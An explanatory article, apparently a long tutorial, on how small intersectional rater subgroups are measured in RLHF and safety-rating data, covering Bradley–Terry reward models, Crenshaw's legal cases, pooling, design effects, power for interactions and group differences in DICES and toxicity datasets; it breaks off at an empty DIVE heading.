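# Small intersectional subgroups in preference learning: sample size, pooling and fairness

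## Learning preferences from many people, and what an intersectional subgroup is

Preference learning means training an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Companies that build chatbots pay people to read conversations, mark what is harmful and choose the better of two answers, then use those judgements to change how the chatbot behaves. These people are called raters (annotators in some papers), and the things they judge are called items.

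Raters disagree, and some of their disagreements follow gender, ethnicity, age or education. Grouping raters by one attribute leaves fairly large groups, but grouping them by several at once produces much smaller intersectional subgroups, or cells. A cell is the set of people who share a particular combination of two or more attributes, such as Black women under 28. Each added attribute multiplies the number of cells. *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity* (Evans, Leckie and colleagues, 2024) crosses two sexes with three ethnic groups, four levels of education, four of income and four of age, which makes 384 cells. Its simulated survey has 33,000 people, yet some cells hold fewer than ten. Pools of raters are usually much smaller, so the cell a researcher cares about may contain only a handful of people.

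### From ratings to a trained model

Raters' judgements come in two main forms. A safety label records whether a single item is harmful, or how harmful it is. A pairwise comparison records which of two responses to the same prompt the rater prefers.

*Intersectionality in AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García et al., 2024) analyses data of the first kind. The data cover 1,340 conversations in which testers tried to provoke a chatbot into an undesirable reply. Between 60 and 104 paid contractors judged each conversation by answering 16 to 25 questions about the chatbot's last utterance, on matters such as harmful content, unfair bias and misinformation. Each rater's answers were then combined into an overall verdict of Safe, Unsafe or Unsure. In one conversation, the human suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot responds with a cheerful send-off. Of 96 raters in the United States,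 61 called the reply unsafe, including 70% of the 23 Black raters and 36% of the 25 White raters.

Comparisons matter more for training, because most people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. Developers use them in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) divide into three stages in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. First, developers take a language model that has already learned to predict text and train it further on good responses that people have written. Next, they collect comparisons and fit a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. Finally, they use the scores to adjust the language model.

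The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The probability that a rater prefers A is then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two responses have equal scores, the probability that a rater prefers either one is 50%. A one-point lead raises a response's probability to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding five to every score changes nothing. Developers fit the reward model by finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. To do this, they add up the logarithm of the formula's probability for each recorded choice and adjust the model until the total stops rising. The reward model is usually a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, so it can score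 responses that no rater has seen.

Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer A. The fitted lead is then about 0.85 points, the logarithm of 70/30. It would be the same if all 100 raters were torn and each chose A with a probability of 70%, so we can't tell from the fitted lead whether raters disagree with one another or are each unsure. As Liu and colleagues point out, the standard model assumes that all raters share one underlying preference.

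In the last stage the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier version of the model:

average reward − τ × (divergence from the earlier model)

Here τ sets how heavily drift is penalised. Without the penalty, training tends to find responses that exploit the reward model's mistakes. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly from the comparisons, but it relies on the same Bradley–Terry assumption. Neither objective accounts for who the raters were, so if the scores do not reflect a group's preferences, the final stage cannot recover them.

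The role of the raters' judgements is less settled than the mathematics. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three views. Raters may be extending the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They may be providing evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have some authority to decide how the system should behave, because they represent the wider population. A minority's disagreement is mostly noise on the first view, but it is part of what the developers set out to record on the third, and also on the second when the evidence concerns community standards.

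A difference between two groups' ratings does not necessarily reflect a difference in values, because ratings may be a poor measure of what raters value. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that the conditions of paid crowdwork and contract work shift what raters reward. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some ratings express no settled preference. When they left out the least consistent raters, the majority's judgment about harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

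### Crenshaw's argument

The word "intersectional" comes from American discrimination law. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced it to describe how courts treated Black women. Her leading example was a suit that five Black women brought against General Motors.

*DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), the Eighth Circuit's ruling on appeal, sets out the facts. Before 1970 the company's St. Louis plant had employed one Black woman, a janitor. It hired 6 more in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. That brought the total to 155 in a workforce of about 8,500, in a metropolitan area where Black women were nearly 22% of the population. When a recession followed, the plant cut its workforce from 8,561 to 6,378 in January 1974, laying off the most recent hires first, and every Black woman except the janitor lost her job.

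The five women argued that layoffs by seniority carried the old exclusion forward. The trial court saw no sex discrimination, since the company had been hiring women for years. It thought the race claim belonged with another case against the same employer. The plaintiffs could sue over race or over sex, it held, "but not a combination of both", and it warned that new protected classes would otherwise multiply by permutation and combination. (The Eighth Circuit did not fully accept this reasoning. It upheld part of the result on other grounds and sent part of the case back.)

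Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, pointed out that the women the company had hired in the earlier years were white, and their record stood in for that of all women. More generally, she argued that courts considered one axis at a time, taking white women's experience as the pattern for sex discrimination and Black men's for race discrimination, and protecting Black women only where their experience matched one or the other. She compared discrimination to traffic at a crossroads, where a person standing in the middle may be hit from one direction or from several at once. On her account, Black women sometimes face the discrimination that white women face, sometimes the kind that Black men face, often both together, and sometimes a kind aimed at Black women in particular.

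A second case in the same paper, *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, involves statistics more directly. The court refused to let a Black woman represent all the company's women, so she could use figures only on Black women. The court then narrowed those figures to women with the right qualifications. Black women held between 0 and 2.2% of the first-level supervisory jobs, and promoting two Black women would have brought the number up to what the court expected. Crenshaw observed that a sample this small could not have shown discrimination even if the plaintiff had proved that qualified Black women existed.

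Her claim is about how institutions such as employers, courts and political movements distribute advantage and protection. Much of this is lost when other fields adopt the idea. In *A Preliminary Framework for Intersectionality in ML Pipelines*, Turcios, Smith and colleagues (2025) criticize machine-learning research for often keeping the overlapping identities but leaving out power and social justice. *Factoring the Matrix of Domination* (2023) cites a fairness paper that built its intersectional variable by joining the ethnicity and marital status columns. Statistical work on small subgroups mostly uses this narrower notion. It can show that a subgroup's ratings differ from other people's, but finding out why takes other evidence.

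### Main effects and interactions

In statistics, a main effect is the average difference associated with one attribute alone. An interaction is the part of a subgroup's difference that the sum of its main effects does not account for. Two invented tables illustrate this. Each divides raters into four cells of equal size and gives the share of raters in each cell who call an item unsafe.

| | Men | Women | Both genders |
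|---|---|---|---|
| Majority ethnic group | 20% | 30% | 25% |
| Minority ethnic group | 40% | 50% | 45% |
| Both ethnic groups | 30% | 40% | 35% |

The main effect of gender is 10 percentage points, since 40% of women and 30% of men call the item unsafe. The main effect of ethnicity is 20 points. Adding both effects to the 20% rate among majority men gives 50%, which is exactly the rate among minority women. There is therefore no interaction, and an analyst could have calculated the rate for minority women from the other three groups.

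Now change the answers and keep everything else.

| | Men | Women | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority ethnic group | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| Minority ethnic group | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| Both ethnic groups | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Women are 20 points above men in the majority and 20 points below them in the minority, but both main effects are zero. A report that gave results by gender, and then separately by ethnicity, would show 40% for women, men, the majority and the minority, and its readers would conclude that the groups agree. The differences come entirely from the interaction between gender and ethnicity, so they appear only in the four inner cells.

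Real data rarely have equal numbers of raters in each cell. If nine in ten raters came from the majority, the second table would show 48% of women and 32% of men calling the item unsafe. Gender would appear to have a large effect because these averages mostly reflect the majority's ratings. That effect would be in the wrong direction for minority women, who are less likely than minority men to call the item unsafe.

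A claim that an interaction exists also needs to state the scale. The effects in the first table add up in percentage points, so the table has no interaction on that scale. But many models of yes-or-no ratings add up logarithms of odds, as the Bradley–Terry formula does with scores. On that scale, the other three cells predict about 53% for minority women, so the same table contains a small negative interaction.

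Leaving out interactions can mislead. *Understanding unequal ageing* (Holman and Walker, 2020) describes a study of referrals for a heart examination that included only main effects and concluded that doctors were less likely to refer women and Black patients. When the analysis included the interaction between race and sex, only Black women had lower odds of referral.

None of this tests Crenshaw's theory. Evans and colleagues stress that her framework is about experiences and the systems that produce them, while a regression captures only the effects of those experiences on some outcome. Finding no interaction neither proves nor disproves that the experiences exist. In the first table, minority women are still 30 points away from majority men, and that gap may matter a great deal to whoever trains the model, whether or not it is the sum of separate gender and minority effects. The framework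 also doesn't require ever finer cells. Holman and Walker note that if researchers keep adding attributes, they end up with one person in each cell and can't say anything about what people have in common.

### Pooling, and two ways to lose a small group

Once an analyst has chosen the cells, they can estimate what people in each cell prefer in three broad ways. Complete pooling uses everybody's ratings to estimate a single value for every cell. No pooling estimates a separate value for each cell from that cell's ratings alone. Partial pooling combines the cell's own ratings with a shared value, giving the shared value more weight when the cell has less data.

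In the second table, complete pooling would put minority women at 40% when the true figure is 30%. With no pooling, the estimate would be right on average, but with five raters in the cell it can only be a multiple of 20%, and replacing one rater with another who answers differently would change it by 20 points. Partial pooling would usually give an estimate between the cell's own figure and the shared one, which adds some bias but makes the estimate vary less from sample to sample.

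A trained model can fail to reflect a small group's preferences in two ways. The first is a wrong estimate of those preferences, either because too few members gave ratings or because the analyst pooled them with people who think differently. The plaintiff in *Moore* had this problem.

The second is outvoting, which can happen even when every estimate is perfect, because a majority label records only one answer. Suppose that 36% of White raters and 70% of Black raters really do find the reply in the lynching-tree conversation unsafe. In a pool with equal numbers of each, 53% call it unsafe and the majority label is Unsafe. In a pool that is 80% White and 20% Black, 43% call it unsafe and the label becomes Safe.

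Collecting more ratings from the small group improves the estimate of its preferences, but the group is still outvoted if the final step weights groups by their share of the population. Giving the group extra weight increases its influence on the result. Coyne thinks this may be justified where raters serve as evidence of community views or as representatives, but probably not where they only extend the designers' judgement. However, extra weight doesn't improve the estimate. With only five raters, it mostly amplifies the effect of which five the company happened to hire.

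## What a handful of raters can show

### Cells multiply faster than raters

Two genders, three age groups and five ethnic groups make 2 × 3 × 5 = 30 cells. Recording three levels of education as well would divide the same raters among 90. The DICES data, which include the lynching-tree example, show how quickly the number of raters per cell falls. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) built this collection of safety ratings to compare demographic groups and describe it in *DICES Dataset*. DICES has at least 60 ratings per conversation, while most projects collect three to five.

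DICES has two parts. In the first, raters in India and the United States each judged some of 990 conversations. In the second, raters who all lived in the United States each judged the same 350 conversations. The researchers planned the second pool as 12 cells of ten people, crossing three age groups with four ethnic groups (Asian, Black, Latine and White). They recruited 123 people and then dropped 19 for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. That left 25 White, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial raters, though the original plan had no multiracial group. The ages were also less balanced than planned, with 49 raters from Generation Z, 28 millennials and 27 older people.

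Splitting these 104 people by gender as well gives 30 cells with an average of 3.5 raters each. If gender, age and ethnicity were unrelated in the pool, it would contain about six Black women from Generation Z and one or two multiracial men from Generation X or older.

Even with the two parts combined, some groups remain very small. Homan and colleagues combined them and list 48 White raters but only 11 multiracial raters, 10 Indigenous raters and one nonbinary rater. Dividing the Indigenous raters by two genders and three age groups would create six cells with fewer than two people in each, on average. Even the group of ten is a compromise, because it combines people from very different Indigenous cultures.

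Larger pools have the same problem, because researchers who recruit more people usually record more about them. A collection of toxicity labels for social media comments has 17,280 raters, but *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) counts 2,535 demographic combinations among them, an average of about seven raters per combination. Some groups are tiny even when defined by a single attribute. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) lists 12 Middle Eastern raters among the 1,303 in PRISM, a collection of feedback on chatbots, and 7 among the 1,039 in CREHate, a collection of hate-speech labels.

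### One conversation, two groups

In the lynching-tree conversation, 9 of 25 White raters and 16 of 23 Black raters called the chatbot's reply unsafe. The gap between 36% and 70% is about 34 percentage points. Different raters would have produced a different gap, and the standard error measures how far such estimates typically stray from the true value. For a share p among n people it is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

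This comes to 9.6 points for each group. The standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the two squares, or 13.6 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about 7 points to about 60. (If researchers repeated the study many times with new raters, about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true gap.)

So the ratings are good evidence that Black raters were more likely to object to this reply, but poor evidence of how much more likely. A gap of 7 points might not change any decision, while a gap of 60 would mean the two groups see the reply in nearly opposite ways. Narrowing the interval to 10 points either way would take about 170 raters in each group, because precision grows only with the square root of the number of raters. For a cell of six raters split evenly between Safe and Unsafe, the same formula gives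 a margin of about 40 points either way, which rules out very little.

The interval also understates the uncertainty if someone chose the conversation because of its gap. If Black and White raters did not really differ on any of the 350 conversations, about 5% of the intervals would still exclude zero by chance, leaving 17 or 18 conversations to choose from. The interval also doesn't account for how companies recruit. It reflects chance variation in which contractors joined the pool, but not any difference between contractors and everybody else.

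### More ratings from the same people

The 23 Black raters each judged all 350 conversations, giving 8,050 ratings. These ratings measure the average view of Black raters less precisely than 8,050 ratings from different people would, because some raters are consistently stricter than others. Once we know how someone rated fifty conversations, we can partly predict their rating of the fifty-first, so it adds less information than a rating from somebody new.

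Write ρ for the correlation between two ratings by the same person, σ² for the variance of a single rating and m for the number of ratings each person gives. The sum of one person's ratings has variance mσ² from the ratings themselves, plus ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by m² gives the variance of that person's average:

(σ² / m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the ratings were independent, the variance would be σ²/m. The remaining factor, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the design effect. *Observed intra-cluster correlation coefficients in a cluster survey sample of patient encounters*, a study of Australian general practice, defines it as the variance under the actual design divided by the variance under a simple random sample of the same size. Dividing the number of ratings by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent ratings that would carry the same information.

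If ten raters give 50 ratings each and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, so their 500 ratings carry about as much information as 32 independent ones. As m grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of raters divided by ρ, so ratings from these ten people can never be equivalent to more than about 33 independent ratings.

| Raters | Ratings each | Total ratings | Effective sample size |
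|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 27 |
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 32 |
| 10 | 350 | 3,500 | 33 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 135 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 500 |

At the same ρ, the 8,050 ratings from Black raters in DICES provide about as much information as 76 independent ratings. An analyst who treated all 8,050 as independent would report a margin of error of about 1 percentage point on a share near 50%, when the real margin is about 11 points.

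Medical researchers face the same problem when they sample several patients from each clinic. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the two extremes. If patients at the same clinic are no more alike than patients from different clinics, the effective sample size is close to the number of patients. If patients at the same clinic are identical, the effective sample size is the number of clinics, because measuring a second patient at a clinic adds no information.

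The value of 0.3 is only an illustration. ρ will vary with the question and the kind of item, and with ρ = 0.1 the ceiling for ten raters would be 100. But ρ is unlikely to be zero. In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), each participant judged 30 emotional scenarios. The researchers split each person's scenarios at random into two halves and found that departures from the consensus in one half correlated at 0.66 with departures in the other. This shows that much of what makes a rater unusual is stable, but the figure can't stand in for ρ, because it compares halves of a person's work and the judgements were about emotion, not safety.

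Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect of ignoring this. They simulated evaluations by repeatedly drawing items and raters from real datasets. Each evaluation compared a model that imitated the raters with a copy that had a fraction of its answers scrambled (30% in the main results), so a good test should show that the first is better. In the toxicity collection, the same raters labelled each batch of 20 comments. When the researchers ignored the batches and drew raters separately for every comment, 500 ratings were enough for a statistically significant result on seven of eight measures. When they kept the batches together, four of those seven needed 2,500 ratings and the other three needed 1,000. An analyst who ignored the batches would therefore collect far too few ratings.

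Extra ratings from the same people show which conversations a group objects to. Because every DICES rater judged the same 350 conversations, one group cannot look stricter merely because it received worse ones. But each person's other 349 ratings add no direct information about the lynching-tree conversation, which still has ratings from only 23 Black raters.

### The price of an interaction

Estimating an interaction usually takes far more people than estimating a main effect. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, Gelman (2023) derives how many more are needed for an experiment with two treatments and two kinds of people, and the same algebra applies to raters.

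Divide N raters equally among four cells, by gender and by majority or minority ethnic group. Let σ be the standard deviation of ratings within a cell. The main effect of gender compares N/2 women with N/2 men, so its variance is

σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N

and its standard error is 2σ/√N. The interaction is the gender gap in the minority minus the gender gap in the majority. It uses four averages, each from only N/4 people, and the errors of all four add up:

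4 × σ²/(N/4) = 16σ²/N

The interaction's standard error is 4σ/√N, twice that of the main effect. If the interaction is also half the size of the main effect, its ratio to its standard error is a quarter of the main effect's. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so making up that factor of four takes 4² = 16 times as many people.

Suppose women are 20 points more likely than men to call an item unsafe, and ratings are split about evenly overall, so σ is about 50 points. With 196 raters, the standard error of the gender effect is 7.1 points, which gives the study an 80% chance of a significant result, known as its power. Detecting an interaction of 10 points with the same power would take 3,136 raters.

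The first half of this argument is arithmetic, but the second assumes that the interaction is half as large as the main effect. Gelman regards that as a reasonable default, since people tend to speak of a main effect when it is fairly stable across groups. An interaction as large as the main effect needs only 4 times the sample, and one twice as large needs no more than the main effect does. The earlier invented table, in which women were 20 points above men in the majority and 20 points below them in the minority, has an interaction of 40 points and no main effects. The same 196 raters would have an 80% chance of detecting that interaction. The 16-times rule applies to the more ordinary case in which a cell departs modestly from what its main effects predict, so it is no reason to expect large reversals to go unnoticed.

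The definition of a main effect also matters. Some analysts define the effect of gender as the gap within a reference group, such as the majority, instead of the average gap over everyone. That gap rests on half as many people, so it is harder to estimate, while the interaction is as hard to estimate as before. The interaction's standard error is therefore only about 1.4 times the gap's, and an interaction half the size of the gap needs 8 times the sample.

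All this assumes equal cells. In general the variance of the interaction is

σ² × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + 1/n₃ + 1/n₄)

where the n's are the numbers of raters in the four cells. The smallest cell contributes the largest term. With 400 raters and σ at 50 points, four cells of 100 give a standard error of 10 points. If one rater in ten belongs to the minority, the cells hold 180, 180, 20 and 20 people and the standard error rises to 16.7 points. Getting back to 10 would take nearly 2.8 times as many raters. If the minority's 40 raters include only 5 women, it rises to 24.5 points, and even unlimited numbers in the other three cells could not bring it below 22.

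Simple comparisons between groups of unequal size have the same limit. If all ten Indigenous raters and all 48 White raters in DICES had judged one conversation on which opinion was evenly split, the gap between the groups would have a margin of error of plus or minus 34 percentage points. Hiring thousands more White raters would reduce that margin only to 31 points.

### Why significant results exaggerate

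Only a large estimate can reach significance in a small sample. In the earlier example of 196 raters and a true interaction of 10 points, the standard error is 14.3 points, so an estimate has to exceed 28 points to be significant, nearly three times the true value. Gelman calculates that estimates reach significance about 10% of the time, and that those that do are on average more than three times too large. Here they would average about 34 points.

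Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, recommend that researchers calculate two numbers before trusting a significant result. The Type M error, or exaggeration ratio, is the factor by which a significant estimate is likely to overstate the true effect. The Type S error is the probability that a significant estimate has the wrong sign. In the example above, about 4% of significant estimates would have the wrong sign, leading an analyst to conclude that the gap between women and men was smaller in the minority than in the majority when it was larger. Both calculations need a plausible guess at the true effect from outside the data, which Gelman and Carlin consider the hardest part.

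For the lynching-tree conversation, a gap between Black and White raters has to reach about 27 points to be significant. If the true gap were 15 points, about one study in five would find a significant gap in the right direction, and those gaps would average 34 points, the same as the gap observed in DICES. We therefore can't tell from the ratings alone whether the true gap is 34 points and the sample is typical, or the true gap is 15 points and the sample exaggerated it by chance. Other evidence would help, such as similar gaps on other conversations about racial violence or ratings from a second pool of raters.

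This is a reason to distrust the size of a striking result from a small cell, but not to assume that the cells are alike. A non-significant result also proves little. As Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, point out about medical audits, a clean subgroup test may mean only that the subgroup was too small to test. Gelman advises researchers to stop expecting near-certainty about interactions and report the uncertainty. He also notes that the 16-times rule doesn't generally apply to Bayesian estimates, which use information from outside the cell.

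### Groups that are missing from an item

So far, each group has had at least a few raters on the item in question. With the usual three to five raters per item, a small group often has none. Suppose that a group makes up 2% of a large pool and that a company assigns five raters to each item at random. The chance that any one of them comes from outside the group is 0.98, so the chance that all five do is

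0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90

Out of 1,000 items, about 96 have at least one rater from the group and only about 4 have two or more, so there is almost no way to tell whether members of the group agree with one another. Having at least one member on 95% of items would take 149 raters per item.

Groups that are not especially small are often absent too. If a group makes up 10% of the pool, an item with five raters has none from that group 59% of the time. *NUTMEG* (2025) proposes a method for recovering each group's opinions when some raters are careless, and tests it on simulated data with a minority of 10% to 50% and 3 to 15 raters per item. The method needed more ratings per item to estimate the views of smaller minorities. This is unsurprising for the smallest minorities, because a 10% group has no raters on 73% of items when each item has three raters, and on 21% when each has 15.

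Rating comments in batches widens the gaps in a group's coverage. In the toxicity collection, a group with no rater in a batch rates none of that batch's 20 comments. The group's total number of ratings may look adequate even though those ratings cover only certain batches.

When a cell does appear, it may contain only one person, which distorts measures of agreement. In *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024) sampled 5,000 of the toxicity comments, with five raters each, and measured what share of a group's raters chose the group's most popular answer. The share was 90.5% among Democrats and 93.7% among Democratic women, which makes the women seem more united than the party. But smaller groups score higher by default, since a lone rater always agrees with herself. When the researchers compared each group with random groups of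 raters, Democrats agreed more than expected and Democratic women agreed less than expected.

### Ways to spend a rating budget

A company that wants to hear from a small group can change whom it recruits, which items they rate, or how many people rate each item.

With proportional recruitment, each group's share of the raters matches its share of the population. This suits estimating the population's average, but a group that makes up 2% of the population gets only 20 of 1,000 raters. Recruiting more of its members and then weighting their ratings back down makes the population estimate only slightly less precise. The table gives 95% margins of error for the share of people who call one item unsafe, when opinion is about evenly split and each rater judges the item once.

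| Raters from the 2% group | Other raters | Margin for the group | Margin for the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 980 | ±22 points | ±3.1 points |
| 100 | 900 | ±10 points | ±3.2 points |
| 500 | 500 | ±4 points | ±4.3 points |

Increasing the number of raters from the group from 20 to 100 more than halves the margin of error for the group and hardly changes the margin for the whole population. Increasing it to 500 makes the population estimate somewhat less precise, and would require finding 500 willing people in a group that makes up one person in fifty.

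Equal recruitment extends this idea to every cell. The target for the second DICES pool was ten people in each of 12 cells. For DIVE, a collection of ratings of AI-generated images, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025, *Whose View of Safety?*) recruited 23 to 25 people in each of 30 cells of gender, age and ethnicity. After they excluded careless raters, 637 people remained, about 21 per cell. Each rater judged roughly 50 of the 1,000 images, so each cell supplied about one rating per image. We can learn almost nothing from this design about how Black women over 44 see one particular image, but we can learn something about how they rate images in general. With ρ = 0.3, a cell's thousand or so ratings carry about as much information as 67 independent ones, enough to look for differences between cells, which Rastogi and colleagues found.

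DICES has a sixth as many raters as DIVE, but each of them judged every conversation. The total number of ratings is similar, with 36,400 from the 104 raters DICES kept and about 32,000 in DIVE. DICES therefore has far more ratings of each conversation, which makes it better for studying single conversations, while DIVE is better for comparing cells because it has more people. Recruiting equal numbers for each cell also leaves little room for losses, since dropping two or three careless raters from a cell of ten removes 20–30% of it.

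A company can also have items rated by members of the groups they concern. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) uses 120 comments about particular groups, each rated by at least 50 members of the group it is about, which gives each comment a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. *ModelCitizens* (2025) covers more posts but collects only six ratings for each, half from the targeted group and half from outsiders. Three members can give only a rough idea of what their group thinks about any one post. The researchers chose the eight groups partly because the recruitment platform had plenty of raters from them, so this design may also leave out the smallest groups.

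Whether to collect more ratings per item or rate more items depends on what the ratings are for. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) summarises simulations from *Forest vs Tree*, a paper Korn and Welty wrote with Deepak Pandita and Christopher Homan. The simulations varied the number of items from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500 to find which combinations could reliably distinguish a better model from a worse one. More items generally help more when the score measures how often a model matches the majority's answer, while more raters per item, often more than ten, help more when it measures how closely a model matches the whole spread of opinion. With the right split between items and raters, about 1,000 ratings could be enough.

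Some evidence favours labelling more items with fewer raters each. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a result by Dorner and Hardt that, under particular assumptions about yes-or-no comparisons, a large enough budget can be better spent on new items than on repeated labels. On the toxicity data, Pandita, Welty and colleagues likewise found that one rater per comment was best for majority accuracy. But in DICES, when they tracked raters across conversations, 40 raters were best for the same measure.

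These simulations compare models using the pool as a whole, and small groups need more. Ten raters per item include, on average, one-fifth of a person from a group of 2%. Homan and colleagues recommend that when money is short, each rater should judge fewer items and each item should have more raters, which may also reduce fatigue and exposure to harmful material. The design effect supports this, up to a point. Finding and screening a new rater costs money, and if it costs as much as C extra ratings, the most precise group average for a given budget comes from asking each person for about

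√(C × (1 − ρ) / ρ)

ratings. With ρ = 0.3 and a recruitment cost equal to 20 ratings, that is about seven ratings per person, far below the 50 in DIVE or the 350 in DICES. A rarer group costs more to find, so its members should each judge more items. But to learn what the group thinks of a particular item, the company needs several members on that same item. Getting ten of them by random assignment would take about 500 raters per item, whereas a company that knows who belongs to the group can simply ask ten.

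## Group differences found in toxicity and safety labels

Researchers began comparing groups' toxicity ratings before chatbots came into wide use. They have generally found differences, usually modest on average but sometimes very large on particular items. Explaining these differences has been harder. Two groups may rate a comment differently because they disagree about what is acceptable, because one group knows something about the comment that the other doesn't, or because they use the rating scale differently.

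### Early studies of toxicity

Deepak Kumar and colleagues published the toxicity collection with 17,280 raters in 2021. The raters scored 107,620 comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) report in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* that religion, age and sexuality had the clearest statistical effects on these scores. Even mildly religious raters were more likely to give high scores.

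For *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) recruited separate pools of African American raters, LGBTQ raters, and raters in neither group, all in the United States. All three pools rated the same comments, many of which mentioned those groups, and their ratings of the identity-related comments differed significantly. To keep the pools separate, the recruiters assigned anyone who was both Black and LGBTQ to only one pool, so Black LGBTQ raters never appear as a group. Every rater had to answer at least 75% of the screening questions correctly, which may have narrowed the differences by favouring people who already shared the researchers' idea of toxicity.

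Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, measured raters' beliefs as well as their identities. In the larger of their two studies, 641 people in the United States rated 15 short posts. Black raters gave the five anti-Black posts an average offensiveness score of 3.85 out of 5 and White raters 3.59, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. Women scored these posts 0.32 standard deviations higher than men did. Raters with more racist beliefs scored them lower, with a correlation of −0.51. This association is much stronger than the differences by gender and race, which are about 0.16 and 0.10 when expressed as correlations.

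This is evidence that values explain much of the disagreement, but the comparison is probably biased in favour of beliefs. The questionnaire measured denial of racial inequality, and one of the posts played down anti-Black racism, so part of the correlation may just reflect whether raters agreed with the post. In the smaller study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters per post. Raters with more racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower scores, while raters' race and gender were not significantly associated with those scores. The study had only about 35 Black raters, so this is weak evidence that no difference exists.

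Sap and colleagues also found that more conservative raters rated anti-Black posts as less toxic but posts in African American English as more toxic. A general tendency to give high or low ratings would have shifted both in the same direction. The direction of gender differences also varies. Goyal and colleagues cite an older analysis of Wikipedia comments in which women gave lower toxicity ratings than men.

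### An index of agreement within groups

Averages miss some differences. Two groups might each call 30% of conversations unsafe but object to different ones. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, proposed the Group Association Index to detect this:

index = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

Raters who nearly always answer Safe will often match by luck, so both parts of the index allow for chance:

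agreement = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose half of all ratings are Unsafe, so two ratings picked at random would differ 50% of the time. Two members of a group differ on 35% of conversations, while a member and an outsider differ on 40%. Corrected for chance, agreement is 1 − 0.35/0.50 = 0.30 within the group and 1 − 0.40/0.50 = 0.20 with outsiders, which gives an index of 0.30/0.20 = 1.5. An index of 1 would mean that members agree with one another as much as with outsiders, and an index below 1 would mean that they agree more with outsiders. A large index can reflect a small gap in raw agreement, which in this example is 65% within the group and 60% with outsiders.

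To test whether an index value could be due to chance, the researchers repeatedly shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters, leaving each person's ratings intact, and recalculate the index each time. This shows how much the index varies among random groups of the same size. It also avoids treating hundreds of ratings from one person as independent.

The table gives some of the results for the 104 DICES raters.

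| Group | Raters | Agreement within group | Agreement with others | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All White raters | 25 | 0.145 | 0.159 | 0.91 |
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

White men agreed with one another unusually often and White women unusually rarely, but grouping by ethnicity alone hides this because White raters as a whole look unremarkable. The results for all five gender-and-ethnicity groups in the table are significant at the usual 5% level. After a correction for the number of tests, only the index for White men, which is based on nine people, remains significant.

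Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute the men's agreement to their choosing Safe almost three times as often as Unsafe. This can't be the whole explanation, because the agreement measure corrects for chance, which should remove most of the effect. Nine people who each chose Safe at random three times out of four would have an agreement score of about zero. The men must also have tended to object to the same conversations.

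The researchers found more differences in D3, a much larger collection in which 4,309 people from 21 countries rated social media posts for offensiveness. The index was 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africa, 1.31 for North America and 1.22 for Western Europe, and all three remained significant after correction. It was highest, at about 2.2, for people over 50 in China and culturally related countries, even though members of this group often disagreed. Their agreement with one another was only 0.137, but the index is high because that figure is divided by their agreement with everyone else, which was just 0.061.

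### DIVE: gender, ethnicity and age together

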